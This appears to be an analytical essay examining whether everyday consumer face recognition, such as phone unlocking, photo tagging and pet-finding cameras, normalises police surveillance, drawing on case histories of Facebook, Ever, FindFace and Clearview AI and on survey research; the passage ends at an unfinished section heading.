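# How friendly consumer applications change public acceptance of AI surveillance

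## The claim, the terms and how it could be tested

Police forces, border agencies and makers of consumer gadgets now use many of the same AI techniques. The software in a phone that recognises its owner's face works on the same principles as the software that picks a wanted person out of a crowd. In February 2026 the camera maker Ring advertised a feature that uses a network of doorbell cameras to look for a lost dog, and such a network could in principle look for a person. An ability like this is a dual-use capability. It serves friendly applications, which people choose and tend to like, and with little change it also serves coercive uses, in which an authority applies it to people who have not chosen it.

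The claim is that friendly applications make coercive uses easier to accept. Someone who unlocks a phone with a glance every morning, or hopes a neighbour's camera will spot a lost dog, gets used to automated recognition as a convenience and objects less when the police want to use it. Lawmakers, who own the same phones and answer to the same people, also object less. Privacy scholars use "normalisation" for the process by which a practice people once found intrusive comes to look ordinary. The American law professor Woodrow Hartzog makes one of the strongest versions of the argument in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*. He argues that even uses that seem benign can start normalisation, and that only a ban on face recognition will stop it.

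### What the software does

Most of the argument concerns face recognition, and much of it depends on how the software matches faces. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe the steps in *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024). The software finds a face in a photograph, straightens and crops it, and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels on a side. A neural network then converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on large collections of labelled photographs until the template barely changes when the same person ages, turns their head or stands in bad light, but differs from one person to the next. To compare two faces, the software measures how far apart their templates are and reports a similarity score.

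Each developer uses its own scale for that score, which may run from 0 to 1 in one product and from 0 to 19,000 in another, and the score is not a probability. Whoever runs the system therefore has to pick a threshold, the score above which it reports a match. A higher threshold wrongly matches fewer strangers, but the system also misses more of the people it should recognise.

A phone performs verification, or one-to-one matching, by checking the face in front of it against the one its owner stored. Police searches are identification, or one-to-many matching, in which the system looks for a face among many stored faces. Live face recognition does this as people pass a camera, checking their faces against a watchlist of people the police are looking for. The Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) distinguishes verification from identification in the same way.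 Grother, Micheals and Phillips (2003) showed, in a paper for the US standards agency NIST, that verification is mathematically a special case of the watchlist task, with only one person on the list.

A longer list brings more chances to go wrong. Take a false match rate of one in a million, meaning that one in every million comparisons between different people's faces scores above the threshold by accident. That is close to the figure in Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology*, where the company puts the chance that a random stranger could unlock someone's iPhone at less than one in a million. A stranger who picks up the phone sets off one comparison and almost never gets in. Now let 50,000 people walk past a camera that checks each of them against 10,000 names:

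50,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 500 expected false matches

The camera's matching is exactly as good as the phone's, but the camera has made half a billion comparisons instead of one. The phone shows the same effect on a small scale. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, the odds of a false match rise to 1 in 500,000 once the owner stores two appearances.

The figure of five hundred is an illustration, and current police systems can do much better because their operators set the threshold far higher. The National Physical Laboratory tested one system for British police and reported the results in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026). At a threshold that some police deployments have used, the false alert rate was 1 in 5,700 passers-by with a watchlist of 18,000 images and 1 in 57,000 with 1,800, after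 the laboratory scaled its results by the same multiplication as above. With the longer list, 50,000 passers-by would produce about nine false alerts, which implies roughly one false match per 100 million comparisons. The false-alert estimate is uncertain, since only three of the 401 test subjects set off any false alert at that threshold, even with a list of 180,000. The system also missed people on the list 11 per cent of the times they walked by. Computer Weekly reported a similar false alert rate for software from the Japanese firm NEC, 1 in 6,000 with a 10,000-image list. A trial system at Berlin's Südkreuz station did far worse, wrongly flagging about one person in 200, or 600 people a day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Show Your Face and AI Tells Who You Are*.

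Detectives who search a mugshot database with a picture from a crime scene usually set no similarity threshold. The National Academies explain that the software then returns the most similar faces whether or not the suspect is in the database, and a human reviewer has to decide whether any of them match. Someone whose phone has unlocked reliably for years has therefore learned almost nothing about how often a watchlist camera or a mugshot search will pick the wrong face.

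Accuracy is only one difference. Apple keeps the face data on the phone, where the owner can delete it, while a watchlist camera processes everyone who passes. Whether a system is one-to-one or one-to-many also doesn't determine whether its use is friendly or coercive. Photo tagging is a one-to-many search that people do for fun. The National Academies' *Use Cases* chapter mentions gambling addicts who enrol themselves in a database so that casino cameras will pick them out. It also mentions border kiosks that compare a traveller with their own passport photo, which is a one-to-one check done for a border agency.

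### Function creep, and three things that can change

Critics often call the spread from friendly to coercive use "function creep". In everyday speech, the term covers any spread of a system or its data beyond the original purpose. Koops (2021), who found no earlier paper on the concept itself, defined it more narrowly in *The concept of function creep* as a change in a data-processing system's proper activity that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The system has to end up doing a different kind of thing, and people have to fail to notice or admit that it does. In the abstract for Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, Koops explained that this lack of acknowledgement separates creep from innovation, because the change needs a debate and does not get one. A phone maker that announces face unlock is innovating, while a camera company that quietly let the police search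 its customers' footage would be a case of creep.

Kornweitz, in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, objects that definitions like this one make creep look like an exception. Developers build face recognition so that customers can put it to new purposes, and on this view creep is how such systems normally operate. That seems right as a forecast, but it doesn't really answer Koops's point, because a change that every engineer could foresee may still happen without anybody discussing it.

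Function creep, on either account, happens to a system. Whether anyone's opinion moved is a separate matter, and so is whether the law moved.

Technology can spread from consumer applications to surveillance without a change in public opinion. In 2014, researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on between 800 and 1,200 photos of each of 4,030 people. The gain in accuracy was large enough that face recognition suppliers largely replaced their older methods with this one over the following decade. Photos from a social network thus helped improve an industry that also sells to the police.

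Opinion can also change when people merely think data might be put to a new use, even if the data are not shared. Kornweitz recounts how the World Food Programme, which keeps biometric records of people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis firm known for its ties to US intelligence. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared for their safety, although the Programme said Palantir had no access to personal data.

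Friendly applications can also affect the law. The Congressional Research Service advises Congress to define face recognition carefully, so that a restriction does not accidentally cover people unlocking their own phones. An application can shape a statute in this way because its users would lose something under a broad restriction, whatever they think of the police. *Privacy Nicks* (Hartzog, 2024) describes a slower effect through public opinion, in which people get used to small intrusions and laws based on social norms shift as those norms change.

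Evidence for one kind of change is therefore not evidence for another. Contracts and access records can show that data moved, and the wording of statutes and rulings can show how lawmakers and judges drew on consumer use. Changes in attitude are harder to show, and the claim about friendly applications depends on them more than its supporters usually make clear.

### Why attitudes might move

Attitude transfer is a change in someone's opinion of one use of a technology caused by their experience of, or feelings about, another use. It could work in several ways, and each would produce different results, which is useful for testing.

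The simplest mechanism is familiarity. People may become more comfortable with whatever they encounter often, whether or not they enjoy it. If so, acceptance should build slowly with exposure, and a dull or mildly annoying face scan should increase it about as much as a delightful one. Selinger (2021), in *Normalizing Surveillance*, cites results from moral psychology to support the view that widespread surveillance typically makes people favourably disposed towards it. That evidence applies most directly to practices people already live with. The claim about friendly applications also assumes that getting used to one's own phone helps people get used to a police camera. This could fail to happen, because people may never connect the two.

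People's liking for a consumer application might instead carry over to police use of the same technology. If so, satisfied users should become more favourable to police use, and people whose phones often fail to recognise them should become less favourable. The change could also happen fast, perhaps after a single charming advertisement. It should also depend on labels, because respondents are more likely to connect the two uses when both are called "face recognition" than when one is called "phone unlocking" and the other "biometric watchlist".

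People may also reason from benefits they can see. A phone that recognises its owner every time seems to prove that the technology works, and a recovered dog seems to prove that camera networks do some good. If people reason this way, support for police use should rise with the belief that it is accurate or useful. It should rise most for purposes that resemble the friendly one, such as finding a missing child, and least for scanning a protest. Support should also shrink when people learn the facts. Someone who supports watchlists because their phone always recognises them has a reason to reconsider after learning how many more chances for error there are when 50,000 faces are compared with 10,000 names.

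People surrounded by cameras may stop objecting because they think objecting is pointless, without approving of the surveillance. Asking only whether a practice is "acceptable" cannot distinguish this resignation from a change of mind. The signs of resignation would be flat or falling approval alongside growing agreement that nothing can be done, with fewer complaints and attempts to opt out. If resigned people were offered a real and easy way to refuse, many should take it, whereas people whose minds had changed would not bother.

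Finally, a friendly application could cause backlash, lowering support for surveillance by making it easier to imagine. *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer in Ring's Surveillance* (2026), by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, treats Ring's lost-dog advertisement as a preview of biometric tracking in the streets. Backlash should occur when the application visibly does what the police would do, searching many cameras for one target, and hardly at all when a phone checks a single face in private. It should also be strongest among people who had not thought much about surveillance before.

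Several of these could operate in the same population, and they may cancel each other out. An average change of zero could mean that nobody's view changed, or that half the respondents became more accepting of police cameras and the other half became less accepting by the same amount.

### What would count as evidence

Surveys which find that people who use face recognition on their phones approve more of police use are the most readily available evidence, but also the weakest. People at ease with the technology may be more likely both to use it and to approve of police use. An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose half the population is at ease with face recognition and half is wary. Among those at ease, 80 per cent unlock their phones by face and 70 per cent approve of police use; among the wary, the figures are 20 and 30 per cent. Suppose also that unlocking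 a phone by face changes nobody's opinion. Four in five users then come from the group at ease, so approval among users is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 62 per cent. Among non-users the proportions are reversed and approval is 38 per cent. The survey would show a 24-point gap even though using face recognition on a phone had no effect on approval.

Researchers can try to adjust for this by comparing users and non-users who report the same ease with technology, but survey measures of ease are crude. The adjustment will also hide a real effect if using the phone helped put people at ease.

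Randomised exposure solves this problem. In a survey experiment, researchers show a random half of the respondents an advertisement for, say, a camera that finds lost pets, show the other half an advertisement for the same camera without that feature, and then ask everyone about police searches. The two groups should be equally at ease with surveillance to begin with, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce comes from the pet search. A ten-minute experiment can detect carried-over liking or backlash, but familiarity is supposed to build over years, so a null result is only weak evidence against its effect.

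A panel survey questions the same people repeatedly and can run for years. If a person's support for police cameras rises after they buy a phone with face unlock, their lifelong temperament cannot explain the change, because it was the same before the purchase. But something else may have changed at the same time, such as a burglary that made them want more security of every kind. They may also have already been growing more comfortable with such technology and bought the phone for that reason.

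Sometimes a company launches a product in one place and not in another, which allows a before-and-after comparison with a control. Suppose support for police face recognition rises from 50 to 56 per cent in a city that gets a pet-finding service, and from 50 to 54 per cent in a similar city that doesn't. The estimated effect of the service is (56 − 50) − (54 − 50) = 2 points. This estimate assumes that opinion in the two cities would have changed by the same amount without the service. Nobody can observe this directly, but several surveys from before the launch make the assumption easier to judge, because they show whether opinion in the two cities had been changing similarly until then.

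## Photo tagging and face-lookup apps that became police tools

The argument that playful uses make surveillance more acceptable goes back at least to Ariane Ellerbrok's *Playful biometrics* (2011), published in *The Sociological Quarterly*. People had mostly associated face recognition with airports, police and the war on terror, which Ellerbrok called its "hard" form. It became "soft" when Google and Apple added it to Picasa and iPhoto, programs for sorting personal photographs, and people used it at home for pleasure and convenience.

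Ellerbrok focused mainly on how this affected criticism. Opponents of the hard form had complained that the software could match an innocent person to a suspect when it failed, and that it let the state track people when it worked. Neither complaint applies easily to a photo album. If the software labels an uncle as a cousin, the user corrects it with a click, which also helps the program improve. No official is involved, and the people identifying the faces are enjoying themselves. Ellerbrok concluded that critics needed to think about play itself, which might help to obscure a controversial technology or make it seem normal.

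The evidence came from a case study of products. Deriugina's summary, *Analyze of the Article "Playful Biometrics"*, quotes the main examples, including Photo Tagger, Face.com's add-on for Facebook, which tagged more than 400 million photos in its first month. Ellerbrok noticed that hardly any users commented on the process and took this as a sign that tagging had become routine. That seems right about tagging, but neither the lack of comment nor the number of tags shows whether the same people felt any differently about police cameras.

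Ellerbrok also warned that images and face templates collected by one system might end up in another. The later histories of Facebook, Ever, FindFace and Clearview AI fit this warning fairly well, although photographs, trained models and whole companies moved to new uses more often than templates did.

In a 2005 report, Maghiros and colleagues predicted that acceptance would spread in the opposite direction, through a "diffusion effect" in which citizens who got used to biometrics at borders and government offices would go on to accept them in commerce. If that also happened, people who like tagging and approve of police use may have accepted the police use first.

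### Facebook's tag suggestions

Facebook brought tagging to a much larger public. It introduced face recognition in 2010, as Popular Science recounts, and at first switched it on without asking users. The software compared the photos in which people had tagged someone, stored a summary of what they had in common, and used it to suggest names for new pictures. *Public faces*, by Norval and Prasopoulou, describes a quiet launch with little more than a cheerful blog post about skydiving trips and birthday dinners. Privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, that Facebook was creating biometric identifiers without notice or consent. At a Senate hearing in 2012, Senator Al Franken warned that anyone with a person's faceprint could find and track that person in streets and shops. Facebook's privacy manager answered that the tool improved people's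 experience and left them in control of their information.

Most users didn't seem to mind tagging. Norval and Prasopoulou observe that users reacted less strongly to it than people did to Google Glass, a pair of spectacles with a camera. They think it plausible that people saw tagging as the automation of something they had always done, and that the harmless setting reassured them that nobody would use the data to cause harm. This is an informed guess, based on government reports, industry papers, academic literature and press coverage. If it is right, it counts against attitude transfer, because people who accept tagging on the assumption that the police will never see the results have not come to accept police use of them.

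Illinois requires companies to get people's permission before using face recognition on them, and Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to settle a case under that law. Field (2021), in *Facebook shut down its facial recognition tech but left Meta's door open*, adds that the FTC's $5 billion settlement with Facebook in 2019 also cited face recognition, among many other issues. Meanwhile, Facebook had been lobbying against state laws on face recognition.

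In November 2021 Facebook gave up the feature. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) announced that the company would delete more than a billion people's face templates. By then more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in, which is better evidence that people liked the feature than any figure from the years when it was on by default. The decision to drop it is more striking because hundreds of millions of people had chosen to use it.

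Pesenti, then the company's vice president for AI, cited "growing concerns about the use of this technology as a whole" and the lack of clear rules. The Associated Press' *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021) connected those concerns to misuse by governments and police. If that is correct, the reputation of police face recognition, a coercive use, affected how people felt about photo tagging, a friendly one, and helped end it. Field suspected that lawsuits, fines and bad press mattered more. Both explanations may well be true, since bad press about one use makes a lawsuit about the other more expensive to fight. The company, by then called Meta, later returned to face recognition.

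Facebook ran tag suggestions for its own users, but the training method its researchers published in 2014 reached companies that sell to the police, as did many of the photographs, through Clearview AI. The deletions in 2021 affected neither the method nor those photographs. Facebook also kept its DeepFace model, as the AI scholar Kate Crawford pointed out in a comment reproduced in *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021).

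### Ever and the order to delete its models

Ever began in 2013 as an app for storing family photos and freeing up space on a phone. Its chief executive, Doug Aley, said in *Ever, the photo storage app, has a side business* (Solon and Farivar, 2019) that the company's leaders had realised around the end of 2016 that the app would never grow into the kind of business that venture investors wanted. But the company had an enormous collection of photos in which the same people appeared repeatedly, which is what a developer needs to train face recognition. After announcing its change of direction, it raised $16 million, more than half of all the investment it had received until then. It advertised a private collection of 13 billion photos and videos.

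In a complaint published in January 2021, the FTC described how Ever reused its users' pictures. In February 2017 the company launched "Friends", a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them, and turned it on by default. From September 2017 to August 2019 it combined millions of faces from users' pictures with faces from public datasets to build four new datasets for developing its software. Ever used the technology developed from one of these datasets in both Friends and the products it sold to businesses. Those customers bought a model trained on users' photographs but never received the photographs themselves.

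This is roughly what Koops meant by function creep, because users had almost no way of noticing it. Until April 2019 the privacy policy had one line saying that files might help "improve and train our products and these technologies". The company added a sentence about its business customers a week after the reporters contacted it, though Aley denied that their questions were the reason.

It is less clear whether Ever became a police tool. Its business arm offered to identify faces in body-camera recordings and live video, and promised military clients that it could "enhance surveillance capabilities". But when Solon and Farivar published their investigation in May 2019, it had signed contracts only with private companies, including SoftBank's robot division, and none with police, military or national-security agencies. The case is therefore evidence that a company turned family photos into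 a surveillance product, but not that police used it.

Solon and Farivar also spoke to seven users, most of whom did not know what the company was doing. One swore, said that she had pictures of her children and friends on the app, and deleted it. Another called it a huge invasion of privacy and thought that a company working with "the police, the FBI" should tell people before they download anything. These users had lived with automatic face grouping for up to two years without becoming comfortable with its other uses. But seven people who agreed to talk to a journalist are not a representative sample, and they were reacting both to the surveillance and to not having been told about it.

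The FTC voted 5–0 for a settlement, and the order became final in May 2021. Ever had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, the face templates it had made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos. The last requirement was unusual. A company that deletes only the photos keeps the valuable part, which is what it learned from them. Facebook was able to keep what it had learned when it shut down tagging later the same year. A lawsuit against the company's face-recognition business under the Illinois law had already ended in a settlement that February.

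### FindFace and Moscow's cameras

The Russian face-recognition company NtechLab grew out of an app that identified dog breeds. Over the New Year holidays of 2015, the programmer Artem Kukharenko and his girlfriend labelled 150 photos of dogs of the same breed as their own, and he used them to train a neural network (Turovsky, 2016, *The end of privacy*). He then wrote Magic Dog, an app that guessed a dog's breed from a photo. It attracted about 10,000 downloads and some rude reviews, one of which suggested extending it to people. Kukharenko showed the app to investors and co-founded NtechLab. Later that year, the company's algorithm beat Google's in one test of a University of Washington contest and lost to it in another.

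Maxim Perlin, an advertising man, then proposed putting the algorithm into a consumer app. FindFace launched on 18 February 2016 as a dating service. A user photographed a stranger, and the app looked for that person's profile on Vkontakte, Russia's largest social network. Perlin counted more than 1.3 million downloads by the end of June. People used the app to look for women they had once photographed in the street. Residents of a building in St Petersburg used it to identify two arsonists from lift footage and passed the details to the police. Users of an anonymous forum used it to find women who had appeared in pornography and to write to their husbands and friends.

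In May 2016, less than three months after the dating app's launch, NtechLab agreed with Moscow's city government to test its software on footage from street cameras. The company's dealings with police began before the app. When Perlin first asked why it had no consumer product, Kukharenko told him that it was already negotiating with law enforcement. Russian and foreign intelligence services had also approached it after the contest. The app made NtechLab famous and may have made the city more interested.

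Moscow tried NtechLab's face recognition technology on 1,500 cameras in 2017, and The Bell's *Moscow is expanding its use of face recognition technology* dates its first use to a protest led by opposition politician Alexei Navalny on 12 June that year. NtechLab eventually closed its app to focus on businesses and governments, according to RUSSOFT's *Moscow rolls out live facial recognition system*. The citywide live system started in January 2020, under a contract NtechLab valued at about $3.2 million.

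It is hard to say how much of FindFace went into Moscow's system. Biometric Update's *Moscow launches live facial biometrics surveillance network NtechLab CEO calls world's largest* relays a report that NtechLab built the city's software from scratch. If so, the company and its expertise moved from the app to the city's system, more than any particular program did. There was also a technical reason for new work. A Moscow State University researcher who had taught Kukharenko explained to Turovsky that a network trained on social-media portraits does badly on street footage until it is retrained. Moscow also bought algorithms from other firms, and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022) puts the total at four suppliers. The city would probably have had live face recognition even without a dating app like FindFace.

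The police used the system much as critics had feared. Carlson, Laine and colleagues (2024) interviewed a former local politician for *Kremlin Leaks* who had attended a demonstration for Navalny in January 2021. Officers left him alone that day, but a week later a metro camera recognised him, police took him off a train, and a court sentenced him to 15 days in prison. A lawyer at the Russian rights group OVD-Info told the reporters that police detained at least 141 people in the Moscow metro in 2022 after cameras recognised them, although they had done nothing illegal that day. The European Union imposed sanctions on NtechLab in July 2023. By then Kukharenko had signed an anti-war petition, and he told the reporters that the founders had cut all ties with the company.

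There are only hints about whether FindFace made Muscovites more willing to accept the cameras. When a television host asked Perlin about staying out of the database, he said people should ask themselves why they would want to. He thought stories like that of the arsonists explained the app's popularity. When Moscow expanded the system in September 2017, Bloomberg still introduced the technology through the hit app. The Interpreter's *New Russian Facial-Recognition Tech May Fight Crime But It's Already Misused* objected that the coverage made the technology sound fun and left out its use against activists. Outside Russia, the harassment gave FindFace a bad reputation. Fortune (2016) remarked that face recognition from Facebook and Google still seemed "fun and friendly", and used the Russian app to ask how long that would last. Moscow's government could install cameras without public support,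 so their installation is poor evidence that people had accepted them.

### Clearview AI's first users

Clearview AI's co-founder Hoan Ton-That had a background in trivial apps, including one that put Donald Trump's hair on people's photos, according to The New York Times' *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*. Clearview built a search engine for faces. The company copied more than three billion images from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and other public sites, and computed a template for each. A customer uploads a picture of an unknown person and gets back matching images with links to the pages they came from.

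When Ton-That and Richard Schwartz developed the service in 2017, they did not know who would pay for it. They approached property firms, banks and retailers, and gave logins to possible investors. The Irish Times' *Clearview*, a syndicated New York Times report from March 2020, describes how the recipients used them. In October 2018 the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis saw his daughter in a restaurant with a man he didn't know. He asked a waiter to photograph the man, and within seconds learned that he was a venture capitalist from San Francisco. Catsimatidis also tested a Clearview system in one of his shops to spot people stealing ice cream. Others tried the app at parties. An AI expert who had helped test it ran dozens of searches as a hobby and called it a parlour trick that people liked.

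Clearview found its market in the police. Atlas of Surveillance's *Indiana State Police* lists that force as the company's first paying customer, with more than 5,700 searches. Clearview gave out free trials, and individual officers often decided for themselves whether to use the software. BuzzFeed News reported that a crime analyst in Leawood, Kansas, tried it on a colleague's recommendation, then discovered that a detective in the same department was already using it. The two ran 50 searches before the department decided not to buy it. In Canada, people at police forces and other organisations opened 48 accounts and ran thousands of searches, but only the national police paid.

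All this happened before the public had heard of Clearview. Only a small circle of rich and well-connected people used the app for fun. When one investor showed it to friends and they asked how to get it, he told them they couldn't. An app that almost nobody could use or knew existed cannot have softened public opinion before hundreds of police agencies adopted it. It may have softened the opinion of investors, whose money helped pay for the product. The friendly application Clearview depended on was social media, where people had posted the photographs for their friends to see.

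After The New York Times revealed Clearview AI's work in January 2020, Facebook and Google demanded that the company stop copying their images, people sued it in Illinois and Virginia, and New Jersey's attorney general told police there to stop using the app. Four Canadian regulators concluded in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) that the company had broken privacy law. They held that it needed consent and that its purpose was unrelated to the reasons people had posted the pictures. Clearview, which had already left the Canadian market, disagreed, arguing that it merely did with faces what other search engines do with names.

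### Whether opinion moved

None of this evidence measures public opinion of police face recognition before and after people encountered the friendly application. Ellerbrok studied products, Norval and Prasopoulou studied documents, regulators examined what companies had done, and journalists talked to a few users after the story became public. The histories show that images, models and companies can move from consumer use into surveillance, and that police received the technology in the cases of Clearview and NtechLab, but they provide almost no evidence about attitudes.

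Some of these events could help test whether photo tagging makes people more willing to accept police searches. According to VPNOverview, European regulators made Facebook withdraw tag suggestions not long after the launch, while Americans kept them. If tagging has this effect, support for police searches should have grown faster in the United States than in Europe over the next few years, at least among Facebook users. Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance would make that result much harder to interpret, since they may have affected the two publics differently. The 2021 shutdown is easier to study in one respect, because everyone lost the feature within weeks, but attitudes that took a decade to form might not fade just because the suggestions stopped.

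Facebook paid $650 million and Ever had to destroy its models because they took biometric data from customers without properly asking. Neither penalty stopped any police force from searching faces, and a person could support both and still want the police to have the best software available. The penalties are therefore no substitute for polls on police use. They do show that a friendly use doesn't protect a technology from every objection, since photo tagging was about as friendly as face recognition gets and still ended up in court.

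Pesenti's announcement suggests that, after more than ten years of tagging, Meta did not think people had come to accept face recognition in general. The company had an obvious interest in the answer, but it also had a great deal of information about its users. It described the shutdown as a move away from "broad identification" and towards narrower checks of a person's own identity. It named three "socially acceptable" uses: getting back into a locked account, proving one's identity to a bank, and unlocking a phone.

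## Unlocking a phone with a face, and what surveys of users show

Apple introduced Face ID with the iPhone X in autumn 2017, four years before Meta called phone unlocking "socially acceptable". Some Android phones could already unlock by face, but few owners used the feature, and it worked poorly in the dark. Face ID projects infrared dots onto the face, so it also works at night. The iPhone X had no fingerprint reader, so anyone who didn't want to use Face ID had to type a passcode. Many people therefore got face recognition because they wanted a new iPhone, whatever they thought of the technology.

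CivicScience's *Apple Snapchat Users Face the Music of Facial Recognition Tech* reports that two-thirds of Americans didn't want their phone to recognise their face, based on a poll of more than 5,000 people aged 13 and over. Another CivicScience report, *Concerns Grow Over Consumer Privacy and Facial Recognition Tech*, found that a third of respondents were comfortable with face unlock, and that Apple users were more receptive than Android users. RNZ's *In your face* cites a 2019 American study in which 58.9 per cent were comfortable with it. These figures come from different surveys, which probably used different questions, so they are only tentative evidence that the public was getting used to the feature.

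Getting used to face unlock would not obviously change anyone's view of police cameras. Greiffenhagen, Xu and Reeves point out in *The Work to Make Facial Recognition Work* that verification like Face ID usually happens openly and with the user taking part, while surveillance mostly identifies people without their knowledge. But people call both "facial recognition", and when researchers checked in 2020, "iPhone X" and "police" were among the ten Google searches most closely related to that term.

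### Four countries in 2019

*Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a survey of 6,633 people in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. A Berlin firm recruited the respondents in August and September 2019 through more than 100 apps and mobile sites, which offered small rewards such as vouchers or extra features. People agreed to take part before they knew the topic. The firm set quotas for age and gender and tried to cover each country's regions, so the sample resembles internet users aged 18 to 65. However, people who answer surveys inside apps may be unusually fond of technology.

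Across the four countries, 57 per cent of respondents had seen face recognition used in a smartphone, compared with 38 per cent at airports. The main question was broad: "In general, do you accept or oppose the use of facial recognition technology?" Respondents chose from five answers, from strongly oppose to strongly accept. Kostka and colleagues also asked separately about private and government use. They left out the 8 per cent who had never heard of the technology.

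*Facial Recognition* (2020), an earlier workshop paper by Steinacker, Meckel and colleagues from the same survey, included those people and reported answers to a question about use "in public". The table gives the percentage who somewhat or strongly accepted each use.

| Country | In general | Private use | Government use | Use "in public" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 67 | 71 | 51 | 50 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 50 | 42 | 39 |
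| United States | 48 | 52 | 37 | 35 |
| Germany | 38 | 33 | 38 | 37 |

"In public" could cover cameras in shops as well as police cameras, but in every country the answers are within three points of those about government use. Neither question mentions the police.

In the United States, 52 per cent accepted private use and 37 per cent accepted government use, so at least 15 per cent of American respondents must have accepted only private use. In China, at least 20 per cent did. It is therefore common to accept face recognition in private life but not from the government. This doesn't rule out attitude transfer, since acceptance of government use might have been even lower if nobody had owned a phone that unlocks with a face. In Germany, by contrast, respondents were more willing to accept government use than private use.

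In the survey, only 30 per cent of Americans and 15 per cent of Germans accepted private companies managing face recognition. Kostka and colleagues concluded that respondents were happy to use the technology themselves but didn't trust commercial providers.

### Whether experience predicted acceptance

Kostka and colleagues then tested whether people with more experience of face recognition were more accepting of it. They used ordered logistic regression, which suits answers that can be ranked but have no exact distance between them. It estimates how much each characteristic multiplies the odds of a more accepting answer when the other characteristics stay the same. For example, Americans who thought face recognition more reliable than other ways of checking identity had 2.7 times the odds of a more accepting answer. If 40 per cent of the people who didn't think so accepted the technology,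 their odds would be 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 2.7 gives odds of 1.8 for those who did think so, which means 64 per cent of them would accept it.

There were three hypotheses about experience:

- People who have seen face recognition in many kinds of places accept it more. This held only in Germany.
- People who use it often in private accept it more. This held in China and the United States but not in Germany or the United Kingdom.
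- People who often encounter it in public accept it more. This held nowhere, and in Germany the people who reported frequent encounters were less accepting.

Supporters of the claim about friendly applications would want to cite the second result, but it is not very solid. Kostka and colleagues call the effect strong where they present it, but in their discussion they describe the effects of experience in general as insignificant or small, and note that this contradicts earlier work on familiarity. They also tested three hypotheses in each of four countries and marked results as significant from the 10 per cent level, so about one of the twelve tests would pass by chance. Four passed, which is more than chance would usually produce, but one of the four showed the opposite of the predicted effect.

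A bigger problem is that the regression predicted answers to a question about face recognition "in general", which includes face unlock. Someone who unlocks a phone by face every day has good reason to say they accept the technology, even if they would object to police cameras that use it. Some association between private use and general acceptance is therefore almost guaranteed, and it would not be evidence of attitude transfer. The paper's online supplement contains regressions that separate private from public use, but the findings above all concern the general question.

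The estimates could be too high or too low. The model adjusts for income, which helps because richer people can more easily afford new phones and were also more accepting in three of the countries. It doesn't adjust for trust in government or general enthusiasm for gadgets, so some of the apparent effect of phone use may be due to those. It also adjusts for whether people find face recognition convenient, useful and reliable. If phone use makes people more accepting partly by improving those opinions, the adjustment may hide that part of the effect. The lack of a significant result in Britain is therefore weak evidence that phone use made no difference there.

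The German result on public encounters has a different weakness. A fifth of German respondents said they had seen face recognition in streets or railway stations, although by 2019 only Südkreuz station in Berlin had experimented with it. Kostka and colleagues think some people mistook ordinary video cameras for it. People who already worry about surveillance may well be the most likely to make that mistake. In that case, their opposition would explain the encounters they reported, rather than result from them.

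The workshop paper's evidence bears more directly on the claim because it concerns use in public. In China, the United Kingdom and the United States, people who thought face recognition increased convenience were more likely to accept it in public places. Their liking for an everyday use may have carried over to cameras, or optimistic people may have given optimistic answers to both questions. In Germany the relationship was reversed, and Steinacker and colleagues suggest that Germans may be suspicious of convenience as a selling point. The belief that face recognition increased convenience was not widespread outside China. Only 20 per cent of Britons and 30 per cent of Americans held it, far fewer than said the technology increased security.

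### Does familiarity make people comfortable?

Both papers cite Buckley and Nurse (2019), *The Language of Biometrics*, for the idea that people accept the technologies they know best. Buckley and Nurse recruited 282 people through social media, more than a quarter of whom worked in computing, and asked about ten ways of recognising someone from their body or behaviour. Most had heard of fingerprint recognition (211) and face recognition (179). Eighty-eight had knowingly used face recognition, but only four had knowingly used gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk. Participants generally considered the familiar methods more secure and were more comfortable with them.

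That comparison is between methods that differ in more than familiarity. A fingerprint reader needs a finger on a sensor, while a camera can record someone's walk from across the street, which may be reason enough to dislike it. If familiarity itself matters, people who have used face recognition should be more comfortable with it than people who haven't. Buckley and Nurse looked for correlations within their sample and found no significant ones.

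The study does not show whether people trust the state with their faces, because its text and table contradict each other. According to the text, participants were more comfortable with a government holding their data than with a company, but the table shows more comfort with companies for all ten methods. Some participants also seem to have answered without much thought. In the company column, 36 people were comfortable with having the pattern of veins in their hand stored, though only 31 had heard of the technique.

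A better approach is to follow opinion over time, as Mecke, Saad and colleagues (2024) did in *Do They Understand What They Are Using?* They surveyed 57 people in December 2019 and another 47 in January 2023, mostly students, using the same questions and recruitment method. The share who unlocked their phones with a fingerprint or face rose from 53 to 75 per cent. Face unlock accounted for all of the increase, rising from no users to 12, or 26 per cent of the second group.

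The researchers expected this to change how people saw the technology, but ratings of ease, reliability and privacy concerns stayed about the same. The only significant change was that people in the second group were less inclined to believe the technology works equally well for everyone. Mecke and colleagues wonder whether awareness of bias had grown, but they compared at least nine ratings, so one difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

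With groups of 57 and 47 people, the study could reliably detect only a difference of about 28 percentage points or more on a yes-or-no question where opinion was evenly split. The two rounds also involved different people, and the questions were about logging in, not surveillance. Still, the study is evidence against a large, rapid change in how people feel about the technology on their own phones. If three years of spreading face unlock did little to change even those feelings, a big effect on views of police cameras seems less likely, though the study could have missed a small one.

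### Asking people where they stand

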